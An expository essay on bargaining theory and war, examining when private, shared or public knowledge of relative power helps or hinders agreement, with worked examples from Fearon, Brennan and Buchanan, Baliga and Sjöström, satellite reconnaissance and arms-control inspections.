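# Whether knowing relative power helps or harms cooperation

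## The two arguments and the terms they use

In the study of bargaining, relative power is each party's chance of prevailing if they reach no agreement. For two states, this is usually each one's chance of winning a war, and for two companies in a lawsuit, each one's chance of winning in court. Theorists disagree about whether parties cooperate better when they know their relative power. Scholars of international relations who treat war as a failure of bargaining argue that rivals often fight because one knows something about the balance of strength that the other doesn't, so better information should bring peace. Philosophers and economists in the social contract tradition, which judges rules by whether people would agree to them, argue that parties settle on fair terms most easily when none of them can tell who will end up strong, so better information should make fair terms harder to agree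 on.

The disagreement matters in practice wherever rivals negotiate without an authority above them. States considering whether to admit inspectors, countries drafting a climate treaty and companies racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) must all decide how much to reveal about their own position and how hard to investigate a rival's.

### A war and a treaty

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the case for information with two states dividing $100. They can keep any split they agree on. If they fail to agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and the winner takes the whole sum. Suppose each is certain of winning, one because it has built a weapon its rival doesn't know about, the other because an ally has secretly promised to help. Each then expects to gain $80 from war and will accept no less in a settlement. No split of $100 gives both of them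 $80, so they fight, though at least one of them is wrong about its chances. If they had shared their secrets and found that the odds were even, each would have valued war at $30 (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), and both would have done better with any split that gave each at least $31.

Suppose two states share an unexplored stretch of seabed. They expect to find minerals there over the next fifty years and to quarrel about them. Neither can predict which will then have the stronger navy, and each knows that the other cannot either. They could let the stronger state take what it wants, but each would then face even odds of getting everything or nothing. On average that is worth no more than a certain half, and it leaves the loser with a disaster. So they sign a treaty that divides every find equally. If both had received a reliable forecast of naval strength before signing, the state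 it favoured would have had little reason to accept half.

The reasoning behind the treaty is Brennan and Buchanan's, from *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argue that a person who cannot tell how a rule will affect him concentrates on avoiding the worst outcomes, and so leans towards rules he could live with wherever he ended up. Self-interest is enough to lead him to such rules, even without generosity.

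### What each party knows

Both pairs of states were "uncertain about power", but in different ways. In the quarrel over the $100, each state knew something the other didn't, while in the seabed talks neither state had any such private knowledge.

Private information is something that one party knows and the other does not, such as a document in one company's files that its opponent in a patent suit has never seen. Under shared uncertainty, neither party knows which is stronger, and each knows that the other does not know. The two companies might be in this position while they wait for the court to assign a judge on whom the result will largely depend. Public information about relative power means that both parties know the balance of strength, and each knows that the other knows it, as when a higher court has just decided an almost identical case and both sets of lawyers have read the judgment.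 Both parties can know the balance without knowing who would win, as when two states know that one of them has a three-in-four chance of winning a war.

Cooperation depends on what each party believes about the other's knowledge, as well as on what each knows about their relative strength. If one seabed negotiator suspected that the other had seen a forecast, the offer of equal shares would look suspicious, since a state that expected to dominate would not make it. The negotiator might then sensibly hold out for more. Two equally ignorant parties can thus fail to agree because one wrongly thinks the other is better informed. Agreement can also fail when both know the true balance but one believes its rival does not, because it may then try to bluff.

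Bargaining theorists attribute war to private information rather than to shared uncertainty. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, and parties who agree on the odds can normally find a division that both prefer to an expensive fight. Leaders can also disagree without holding secrets, through wishful thinking or because war is too complicated to predict, but Fearon counts these as failures or limits of reasoning rather than as missing information. The seabed treaty depends on shared uncertainty, and a secret forecast held by one government would undermine it.

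Claims that uncertainty about power causes or prevents war are not very informative unless they specify the kind of uncertainty. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, describe two contradictory literatures. In one, uncertainty about how a war would turn out makes leaders miscalculate; in the other, it makes them cautious. Bas and Schub expect the cautionary effect to be stronger on average. However, they study uncertainty from chance events in the fighting, which affects both sides, so it would be a mistake to apply their expectation to a rivalry in which one side is hiding something.

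Fearon argues that states have reason to hide or misstate what they know, even when both want to avoid the losses of a fight, because each also wants a good deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or it may conceal an advantage because a rival who learned of it could prepare a defence. Each side knows that the other has these motives, so it has little reason to believe a bare announcement. Private information therefore tends to stay private even when disclosure would leave both sides better off.

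### Strength now, strength later, and conduct

The states dividing $100 disagreed about who would win an immediate war. The states dividing the seabed might have known the current balance of power perfectly well, but they did not know who would be stronger decades later. Each could have published a full inventory of its navy on the day of the signing without disturbing the treaty, as long as the inventories gave no clue to the future balance. To that extent, the argument for information and the argument for ignorance are compatible, because one can recommend openness about current strength and still hope that nobody can forecast future strength.

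In practice, knowledge of present power is hard to separate from knowledge of future power, because evidence about the present is usually also evidence about the future. For example, a rival can learn the current size of a fleet by counting warships, and can better predict its size in ten years by also counting shipyards. How much openness about present power reduces uncertainty about future power depends on how quickly and predictably the balance can change, and both vary considerably between fields.

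Information about strength also differs from information about conduct, meaning what a party is doing, and above all whether it is keeping its side of a bargain. A fisheries inspector who checks the size of a catch learns about conduct but almost nothing about which country would win a war, and the two countries may want her there for that reason. An inspector who checks conduct inside a weapons plant also learns something about strength.

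States can also be uncertain about each other's intentions. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", but Fearon objects that states can agree entirely about strength and still fight, because one misjudges how much the other cares about the issue and how much loss it would accept. As with the hidden weapon, one side knows the answer and has reasons to misrepresent it. Learning more about intentions does not always make war less likely, however. British officials in the 1930s were deeply unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war came closer as they grew more confident that nothing Britain could bear to concede would satisfy him.

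### Two veils

The veil of ignorance is an imagined position in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. The philosopher John Rawls proposed it as a test of justice, and its purpose, according to a discussion hosted by the publisher Liberty Fund (2013), is to stop people from rigging the rules in their own favour. The veil of uncertainty is a real situation in which people know who they are but cannot foresee their own future position when they agree on rules. Brennan and Buchanan attribute this uncertainty to rules covering many cases and lasting a long time. They describe a dairy farmer who will fight a cut in the support price of milk, because he can see what it would cost him, but who might accept a general ban on political interference with prices, because he cannot easily work out whether he would gain or lose. Vermeule (2001) gives the case of a decision that will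 mainly affect the decision-maker's descendants. Over a long enough horizon, she cannot predict what they will be like, so she cannot favour them even if she wants to. In practice, such uncertainty is usually only partial. Brennan and Buchanan expect their veil to match Rawls's only in the limiting case, and *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an Econlib essay on their book, leaves open whether the uncertainty widens the room for agreement enough for everyone to consent.

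### Why agreements fail or hold

A commitment problem occurs when a deal that both parties want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a woman wants to sell her old phone to a stranger in another town, and no website or court will enforce the sale. They agree on the price, but if he pays first, she can keep both the phone and the money, and if she posts the phone first, he can keep both. Each of them can see this, so the sale does not happen, and more information about the phone would not change that.

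States are more or less permanently in this position because no court can compel them, and changes in relative power make it worse. If two states both know that one of them will be much stronger in ten years, the rising state can promise not to exploit its advantage, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the advantage. The other state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Powell argues that large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power lie behind several commitment problems that scholars had treated separately. In this example, both states know the current and future balance of power, and their knowledge of the future balance creates the reason to fight.

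The seabed treaty has a related weakness. Ignorance helped the two states sign, but it will not last fifty years. Once one navy dominates, its government will see that it could take the whole seabed, and the fairness of the original terms gives it no selfish reason to hold back. A careful negotiator might raise this objection before signing, without knowing which state would cheat.

The treaty would need to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even without an outside authority. Driving on the agreed side of the road is close to a pure example, because a driver who crosses over endangers himself. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, puts air traffic guidelines in this class but thinks that very few international agreements belong there without some special arrangement. Others can become self-enforcing when the parties expect to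 deal with each other again. A state that would like to shoot down its rival's spy satellites may leave them alone because it expects to lose its own in return. This works only if each side values the future enough to care about retaliation and can notice when the other cheats. Information about the other side's conduct is therefore useful, while information about its strength may not be useful in the same way.

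### What counts as cooperation

An attempt to cooperate can be judged by whether the parties reach an agreement, whether its terms are fair, and whether it lasts. Terms are fair, in the sense that fits both arguments, if a party would accept them without knowing which side of them it would be on. Brennan and Buchanan use the word in a similar way. Fair terms do not always mean equal shares, although they do in the seabed case.

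Students of international institutions already separate some of these questions. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991) distinguishes between whether parties reach an agreement, what it contains, and how long it takes to conclude. Fearon divides cooperation into two tasks, settling the terms and then enforcing them, and shows that what helps with one can hinder the other. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes an agreement easier to enforce. But the terms will also bind them for longer, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones, which may delay agreement.

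Information can have similarly mixed effects. Suppose both states in the $100 example learn that one of them would win a war four times in five. After costs, war is now worth $60 to the stronger state and nothing to the weaker one. Both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state more than $60 and leaves the weaker one something, so they have no reason to fight. Public information has thus produced an agreement, but it has also ruled out an equal split, because the stronger state would rather fight than take $50. Whether the agreement lasts is a separate question, which depends on whether the odds stay the same.

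Monitoring can also either help or harm cooperation. If each seabed state could watch the other's drilling ships, it could catch cheating more easily, and the treaty would be more likely to survive. But if the same surveillance had begun before the signing and had also shown which state was building the larger navy, the two states might never have signed an equal treaty.

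## Two states in a dispute: who knows the balance of strength

The two states dividing $100 are one case of Fearon's general model of when rivals have a settlement that both would prefer to war. States A and B dispute something they can divide, such as a province, whose total value is set at 1. If they settle, A takes a share and B takes the rest. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Each state has a cost of fighting, measured on the same scale, so a cost of 0.1 means that a state would give up a tenth of the province to avoid the fight. A state that cares little about the province therefore has high costs, even if it expects few casualties.

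If p is A's chance of winning, war is worth p minus the cost of fighting to A, and 1 − p minus the cost of fighting to B. A prefers peace if its share is more than p minus A's cost, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p plus B's cost. The bargaining range lies between these two limits. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning and fighting costs each side 0.1, both prefer peace when A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a deal that both sides prefer to war exists whenever fighting is costly.

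This holds only if leaders recognise that p has a single true value, even if they disagree about what it is. They must also not enjoy gambling on a war's outcome. Leaders who dislike risk have an even wider range of acceptable settlements and could settle even if fighting did no damage. The prize must also be divisible. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but states can usually add money or concessions on other matters. Fearon mentions Mafia families who avoided destructive wars by using a lottery to allot construction contracts. He suspects that when leaders call an issue indivisible, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

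If a deal nearly always exists, the question is why states sometimes miss it.

### One dispute, three states of knowledge

Suppose that A's chance of winning, p, is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. The bargaining range runs from 0.6 to 0.8 if p is 0.7, and from 0.2 to 0.4 if p is 0.3. These ranges don't overlap, so there is no single division that both states would prefer to war in either case.

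Under shared uncertainty, neither state knows p, so both put A's chance of winning at 0.5. War is worth 0.4 to B, so B will accept any demand up to 0.6. A demands 0.6, B accepts, and there is peace.

Now suppose that B knows p and A does not. A weak B (p = 0.7) expects only 0.2 from war and will accept demands up to 0.8. A strong B (p = 0.3) expects 0.6 from war and will accept demands only up to 0.4. If A demands 0.4, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.8, half the time B is weak and A gets 0.8, and half the time B is strong and fights, which leaves A with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. That averages 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so A demands 0.8, and war follows half the time.

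If both know p, A demands 0.8 from a weak B and 0.4 from a strong one. B accepts in both cases.

| Who knows p | A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only B | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In this example, the two states go to war because B knows the balance of strength and A does not. They would avoid war if both knew it or if neither did.

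B's average result is the same in every row, so B gains nothing from its private knowledge. A strong B gets 0.6 whether it fights or receives a fair offer, so A, the state taking the risk, bears the whole loss of 0.2 from war. When the balance of strength is public, however, a weak B receives 0.2 and a strong B receives 0.6, instead of a certain 0.4. A government that dislikes risk would prefer the certain 0.4 if it had to choose before learning its strength. A strong B that discovered its strength after accepting 0.4 would have reason to regret the deal. Whether such deals survive is the central difficulty for the proposed US–China agreement on AI.

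A's ignorance does not always lead to war. If A thought the probability that B was strong was above two-thirds, the gamble would be worth less than 0.4 and A would play safe. A would also play safe if war reduced each side's payoff by more than 0.2. Private information is therefore less likely to cause war when fighting is more destructive or when A thinks B is probably strong, though A then keeps the peace by giving a weak B much more than B could have won by fighting.

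Shared uncertainty about power does not guarantee peace either. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, describes a game in which neither state has secrets but each can try to lock itself into a demand, for instance by occupying disputed land. Neither knows whether its attempt will succeed. If they lose little enough by trying, both try, and if both succeed, they are committed to incompatible demands and must fight. If each has an even chance of success, that happens a quarter of the time. The danger in this game comes from the tactics, so a better estimate of p would not remove it.

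### Why B cannot simply say how strong it is

A strong B could announce its strength before A makes its demand. If A believed the announcement, it would demand 0.4 instead of 0.8. But a weak B would make the same announcement, because it would keep 0.6 of the province instead of 0.2. A knows this, so it ignores whatever B says. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements do not themselves affect either state's payoff and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand after every announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

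Refusing A's demand of 0.8 would be more convincing. After a refusal, A can infer that B is strong, and would then like to offer better terms. But if B expected A to relent, a weak B would also refuse, and refusing would no longer show that B is strong. The demand distinguishes a strong B from a weak one only because refusing it carries a real risk of war.

The same difficulty affects other signals, such as mobilising troops, building weapons, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad or making public pledges that would embarrass a state if it backed down. These are more credible than words because they can leave the sender worse off, but A learns something from a signal only if a weak B would lose too much by copying it. In the example, a weak B gains 0.4 by passing for strong, so a convincing signal would have to make a weak B lose more than that. Fearon points out that steps which raise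 the danger of war easily meet this condition, since a state ready to fight fears them less. A state may therefore have to risk the war it wants to avoid to show that it would fight.

### What changes if strength can be proved

Suppose B can open its arsenals and A can trust what it sees. A strong B opens them to prove its strength, and A demands 0.4. If B refuses, A concludes that B is weak and demands 0.8. Either way there is peace, even though nobody has forced B to reveal anything.

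However, the strong B has little reason to cooperate. It gets 0.6 whether it proves its strength or fights, because A makes the only demand and so keeps all the gain from avoiding war. A could give B a reason by promising to demand only 0.35 from a rival that proved its strength. B would then get 0.65, and A would still do much better than the 0.2 it could expect from fighting a strong rival. But B would have to trust the promise, because A could go back to demanding 0.4 once it had seen the arsenals.

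Disclosing strength can also reduce it. Suppose a strong B has a 0.7 chance of winning because it plans a surprise attack, and showing A the plan would cut that chance to 0.5. War would then be worth 0.4 to B, and A would demand 0.6. B would end up with a third less than it could have had by keeping quiet and fighting, so it keeps quiet. A can no longer treat silence as proof of weakness, and the original problem returns. Fearon thinks Japan was in roughly this position before its 1904 war with Russia, when it could neither make Russia believe a bare claim of strength nor explain its plans without weakening them.

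Some facts are easier to verify than others. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that inspectors could establish whether a country has nuclear weapons, but note that the country may still have reasons to refuse inspection. Refusing may deter enemies, who fear it has the weapons, without alarming neighbours who would arm if they knew it did. A rebel group also has reason to hide its sources of money, because revealing them would help the government cut them off.

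### Whether a better procedure could keep the peace

The war in the example might be the fault of the bargaining procedure, since a single take-it-or-leave-it demand is a crude way to bargain. Perhaps the two states could avoid war by making repeated offers or confiding in a mediator. Economists use a method called mechanism design to work out what any possible procedure could achieve when the parties have secrets. The method relies on two conditions that every procedure must satisfy: no party can do better by pretending to be a different type, and none can do better by walking away.

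In the example, a mediator could prevent the war by proposing 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, whatever B's strength. A strong B expects 0.6 from war, so it has no reason to refuse. A does not know whether B is strong and expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it has no reason to refuse either. But A and a strong B expect no more from the deal than from war, and A would rather make the single demand itself, since that gamble is worth 0.5.

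If each side's loss from fighting falls to 0.05, the mediator's method fails. A strong B expects 0.65 from war and A expects 0.45. Together they require 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. The mediator can't solve this by giving a strong B more and a weak B less, because a weak B would claim to be strong.

Baliga and Sjöström show that this failure is general. Let h be the probability that B is strong. If only B knows its strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two states' combined costs of fighting are less than (1 − h) times the difference between a strong B's chance of winning and a weak B's. In the example, h is 0.5 and the difference is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2. Costs of 0.1 each add up to exactly this threshold. If each state's cost is 0.05 instead, the total falls below it, and by their formula the risk of war is at least one-third under any procedure.

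To reduce the risk of war to one-third, a mediator would have to make it risky for B to exaggerate its strength. If B says it is weak, she arranges a peaceful settlement that gives it a share of about 0.38. If B says it is strong, she gives it 0.65 one time in three and otherwise lets the talks collapse into war. A weak B that claimed to be strong would sometimes get the larger share but would more often have to fight, so on average it would gain nothing by lying. The risk is lower than under A's single demand, which leads to war half the time, but the mediator still has to let some wars happen so that B has no reason to lie.

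Baliga and Sjöström assume that the states can sign a binding treaty and that neither gains by striking first, so the result does not depend on broken promises or surprise attacks. They also assume that B cannot prove its strength and already knows it when the talks begin. If the states could reach a binding agreement before either learned anything about its own strength, they could be sure of peace, which they cannot be if they bargain after B learns its strength. With the same prize and the same costs of 0.05, each state would then expect 0.45 from war, so an equal split would satisfy both.

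When both states have secrets about their strength, the threshold is higher the more those secrets would affect the outcome of a war. Baliga and Sjöström find no support in their model for Blainey's view that war is most likely between rivals of similar strength. States that agree they are nearly equal can split the prize nearly equally, whereas war may be more likely if they agree that one is stronger but are unsure by how much.

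Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, reach a similar conclusion under a stricter rule, which lets either state reject a settlement at any stage, even after learning something about its rival from the terms. Their threshold depends on the sum of the chances of victory that the strongest version of each state gives itself. If this sum exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of fighting, no procedure can always be peaceful; otherwise, some procedure can. In the example, A gives itself 0.5 and a strong B gives itself 0.7, so the sum exceeds 1 by 0.2, as before. If fighting costs each state 0.05, the two together require 1.1, and a third country could secure peace by adding the missing 0.1 to the prize.

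Uncertainty about costs is much easier to deal with. Suppose both states know that they are evenly matched and that fighting would cost A 0.1, but A does not know whether it would cost B 0.05 or 0.35. If the two possibilities are equally likely, A does best by demanding 0.85, which B will accept only if its costs are high, so war again follows half the time. But a mediator can always propose an equal split. Since fighting is costly, each state expects less than 0.5 from an even fight, so both accept whatever their costs are. Fey and Ramsay prove that some peaceful procedure always exists when states have private information about costs, as long as both sides know p.

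A procedure that never leads to war must give a state the same expected share however willing it is to fight, since otherwise a less willing state would pretend to be more willing. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a state can benefit from its resolve only where there is some risk of war. In this example, A has the power to choose and is also unlikely to welcome the mediator, because its risky demand is worth 0.625 to it and the equal split only 0.5.

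### Can two rational states both expect to win?

Blainey's account of war centres on mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do well, like the two states that were both certain of winning the $100. He attributed this optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", nationalism, and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men, not to good reasoning. Whether mutual optimism could also lead two governments that reasoned well into war is a separate question.

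Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism about winning could not lead two governments to war. A government that sees its rival preparing to fight can infer that the rival has reasons for confidence, so it should lower its estimate of its own chances. The rival should do the same. If both keep revising their estimates, they should lose their optimism before they fight.

Baliga and Sjöström use a game that shows why the force of the objection depends on how wars start. Two states each hold half of a territory. Each state's strength is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only that state knows it. A state's chance of winning is 0.5 plus half the difference between its strength and its rival's, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each state chooses whether to fight or leave things as they are.

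Suppose that war happens only if both states choose it. A state's choice then matters only when its rival has also chosen to fight. The weakest state willing to fight can only meet rivals at least as strong as itself, so its chance of winning is at most 0.5, and war is worth at most 0.4 to it. It would do better to keep the half it already has. Once it drops out, the same reasoning applies to the next weakest, and so on until no state is willing to fight, including those that started out optimistic.

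Now suppose that either state can start a war alone, which is the rule Baliga and Sjöström use. A state's decision then matters only when its rival would have chosen peace, and a rival that chooses peace is probably weak. This makes attacking more attractive. In equilibrium, every state with a strength above 0.4 attacks. The strongest possible state initially puts its chance of winning at 0.75. If it learns that its rival also wants war, it lowers the estimate to 0.65, but war is still worth 0.55 to it, which is better than half the territory. If both states are as strong as possible, their true odds are even, yet each can reasonably put its own chance of winning at 0.65 after learning that the other wants war.

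Slantchev and Tarar made this kind of reply in 2011, arguing that the 2007 result depends on letting either side prevent a war by refusing to take part. In the standard bargaining model, one side can start a war without the other's consent, and they argued that mutual optimism can then lead rational states to fight. In their later article, Fey and Ramsay treat the unilateral use of force as the natural assumption for world politics and agree that the alternative leads to different conclusions. A state under attack can sometimes avoid fighting by capitulating, as Denmark did in 1940, but it can't keep what it had. The reply therefore seems more realistic for disputes between states. The 2007 objection is still useful where an outside power or a standing agreement protects the existing division unless both sides abandon it.

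Even so, revising its beliefs helps a state less than it might. In the second version of the game, a state with a strength just above 0.4 would prefer peace once it learned that its rival wanted war. But saying so would reveal that it was fairly weak, and the rival would become more eager to attack.

Leaders also may not revise their military estimates much, if at all. If hidden strength were often important, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders think they are less likely to win. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often change their minds about a rival's willingness to fight. He infers that disagreements about strength may come more from the difficulty of predicting wars than from secrets. Baliga and Sjöström cite Blainey's observation that leaders often become gloomier on the eve of war, which is how a government should react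 when it learns that its rival also wants to fight. But leaders can dread a war without changing their estimate of who will win it. If Fearon is right, exchanging military secrets would settle fewer disputes than the model suggests, because two governments with the same information might still disagree.

### When both states know everything

So far, revealing a secret has always helped A, but more information can hurt A when power is about to shift. Suppose A and B divide the province's income, which is worth 1 a year. Each state values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, so the province is worth 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). A war would cost each side 1, and the winner would keep the province forever. A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year, but it will rise to 0.7 next year and stay there. Both states know all of this.

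If B attacks now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning 10 and loses 1 either way, so it expects 6. If it waits, it will be the weaker state. From next year A will be able to demand 0.8 of the income, because B would do no better by fighting than by accepting 0.2 a year. That share is worth 1.8 to B today. The most A can offer this year is the entire income, worth 1. Waiting therefore brings B at most 2.8, less than the 6 it expects from attacking, so it attacks.

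Both states would have preferred a lasting compromise. If A took 0.35 of the income every year and B took 0.65, A would get 3.5 instead of the 2 it expects from war, and B would get 6.5 instead of 6. A would promise this today, but B couldn't rely on the promise because A could demand 0.8 next year and get it (the commitment problem).

B would not have attacked if it had known less. Suppose both states believe that A's chance of winning will stay at 0.3. A demands 0.4 a year, and B accepts. The next year A turns out to be much stronger and demands 0.8, and B gives way because fighting would gain it nothing. There is no war in either year, but B ends up with 2.4 in total, instead of the 6 it could have expected from attacking in the first year. A forecast of the shift would have helped B and hurt A, and it would have caused a war that destroyed 2 of the 10.

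Under Fearon's general condition for this kind of preventive war, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance from next year on, δ is the weight each state gives to next year's income relative to this year's, and c is the declining state's cost of fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. A small enough rise would not cause a war. If A's chance rose only from 0.3 to 0.34, A could prevent the attack by giving B nearly all of the first year's income.

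The condition assumes that only A makes a demand each year. Procedures more favorable to B could keep the peace through larger shifts, but not unlimited ones. Baliga and Sjöström derive a limit for any procedure in which the states can make only short-term deals. With the numbers used here, no such procedure can keep the peace once A's future chance of winning exceeds about 0.54.

In this model, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger. This doesn't require any threat of a later attack by A. Fearon sees something similar in Germany's fear of Russia's growing army before 1914. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading anyone, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise not to. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he probably doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

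A rising state that understands the danger might try to limit its own growth or hand over some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

Concessions can also make the problem worse when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In a variant that Baliga and Sjöström work out, B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the land, and fighting again lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If B holds a tenth of the land, its chance of winning is 0.54, so war is worth 0.44 to it, and it wants more land. If land did not affect power, A could satisfy B with a share of 0.44. But each piece of land A gives up makes B stronger, so B will demand more until it has two-thirds. A would rather fight than let B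 have more than 0.64, so they go to war even though both know all the numbers. If the states can at least make short-term deals, and power changes smoothly as land changes hands, A may be able to avoid war by giving up the land in small pieces.

A large advantage from striking first can likewise leave fully informed states without a deal that either can trust. Suppose A wins with a probability of 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does, and each side's cost is still 0.1. Each side will attack unless peace gives it at least 0.55, so no split can satisfy both. An equal split would be better for both than attacking at the same time, but each could gain more by attacking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every stable deal. He thinks they more often narrow the range of deals that would hold, which leaves less room for error when the states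 also have secrets.

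## Revealing strength to a rival state: satellites, inspections and AI

If hidden strength leads to war, states should fight less once they can see more of each other's forces. Reconnaissance satellites offer a way to test this prediction. The first ones flew around 1960, and since then a growing number of governments have been able to photograph a rival's bases without its permission.

### What satellites changed

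Political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke used records of military disputes from 1950 to 2010 to compare governments that operated reconnaissance satellites with governments that did not. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that governments with satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. The difference remained after they accounted for material power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They call it statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but do not give its size in the article.

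Early and Gartzke think that satellites discourage attacks because everyone knows about them. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it. For example, a government that finds a hacker in its network can block the hacker's access. But a general who knows that a satellite is overhead still can't easily hide an army from it, and shooting it down could start a war, so an attacker can't count on surprise the way Japan did at Pearl Harbor in 1941. The satellite's owner also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

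Satellites also help an attacker find targets, but Early and Gartzke argue that when both sides know about an advantage, the weaker one usually makes concessions. A secret advantage is more dangerous, because a state that discovers a gap in its rival's defences can't threaten to exploit it without prompting the rival to repair it, so it is tempted to attack instead. If this is right, satellites lead to fewer wars but also to more one-sided settlements, such as the one between two states that both know one of them would win four times in five.

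The main weakness of the comparison is that governments do not acquire satellites at random. Most of the early owners were rich or militarily strong, and several had nuclear weapons, which discourage attacks whether or not a country has satellites. Controlling for material power probably removes only part of this difference. Commercial satellite images make a better test, because weak states can buy them too. In a later article for Good Authority, a political science website, Early and Gartzke say that a limited test suggests these images also reduce aggression. However, good commercial images became widely available only around 2000, so the test covers about a decade.

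The finding also fits the argument about surprise better than Fearon's argument about bargaining. By his reasoning, a satellite should stop its owner from demanding too much of a strong rival, so the owner should provoke fewer wars. Early and Gartzke instead measured how often other states attacked the owner. A government might decide against such an attack simply because it could no longer surprise the owner, even if the two sides had never disagreed about who was stronger.

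Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard case for Gartzke and Early's view. Some weeks earlier, they had written in Good Authority that satellites had made the Russian build-up impossible to deny. Without surprise, Russia would need a much larger force, which they thought might make President Putin hesitate, and Western governments had had time to threaten sanctions. They also warned that exposure does not always stop an aggressor. After Russia invaded, they noted that the images were helping Ukrainian soldiers prepare their defences.

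Russia's invasion of Ukraine illustrates how much a photograph of an army leaves out, though one war can't refute a claim about what happens on average. Russia's tanks were visible, yet its leaders still appear to have expected a quick victory. They misjudged how well each army would fight and how hard Ukraine would resist, neither of which shows up in a satellite image.

### Secret allies

Hidden strength is hard to study because states that hide it successfully leave little evidence. Secret alliances are a partial exception because they are often written down, so historians can read them later.

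In a second article, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Bas and Schub used secret alliances to study private information. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its rival believes, so both may expect to do well in a war. Bas and Schub concluded that this mutual optimism is a plausible and important cause of conflict.

Secret alliances could be common before wars without causing them, because a government that already expects a war has more reason to look for secret allies. Historians also know only about the alliances that came to light, and a war is one of the events most likely to reveal them, because the ally may then have to fight.

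Both lines of research compare hidden with visible strength, and both give some support to the view that hidden strength is more dangerous. They don't show what happens when neither side knows the balance of power, so we can't use them to judge whether making strength visible is better than leaving both sides ignorant.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Satellites can't see inside buildings. To prove what it is or isn't doing there, a state has to let its rival in.

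States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals could often have reached the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to limits because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting state how to win a war. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, they argue, because a state can usually remove its rival's fear by admitting inspectors.

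In the model, state A wants to stop state B from building a new weapon. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. A war now would leave A with 60 and B with 30, and would destroy the other 10. B can run a secret weapons programme for 0.5 a month, with a one-in-ten chance of success each month, and the finished weapon would let it demand 80. If A waits a month before attacking, it can expect only about 56, so it prefers to attack at once. Both would do better with a deal in which B gives up the programme and they share the 10 that war would destroy.

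A can get 60 by fighting, so it can offer B at most 40. Suppose that A's satellites have a 20% chance of detecting the programme in any month. If B accepts 40 and cheats for a month, it has a 10% chance of getting the weapon, which would give it 80. If the programme doesn't succeed that month, B gets 30 if A catches it and 40 if A doesn't. After the cost of the programme, cheating is worth 41.7 on average, more than the 40 from complying. B would therefore cheat, so A won't make the offer. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 50%, cheating would be worth only 39, and B would keep the deal.

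In this example, a deal is possible once the chance of detection reaches about 39% a month. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher when cheating would succeed faster or matter more. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less.

Now suppose that the inspectors also learn where B's air defences are weak, and that this raises the value of war to A from 60 to 70. A will keep the deal only if it gets at least 70, which leaves 30 for B. But B could expel the inspectors and start arming before A had time to react, which would be worth 34.5 to B. Together they want 104.5, but there is only 100 to share. The deal can survive only if inspections raise the value of war to A no higher than 65.5. Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement. A deal is possible only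 if some form of inspection satisfies both requirements.

The obstacle to a deal is a commitment problem: A, the inspecting state, can't commit to ignoring what its inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If A could watch B perfectly and learned nothing else of military use, cheating would only start the arms race that would have happened without a deal, and A would be no worse prepared for it. They assume that inspections are cheap compared with arming and that inspectors rarely raise a false alarm.

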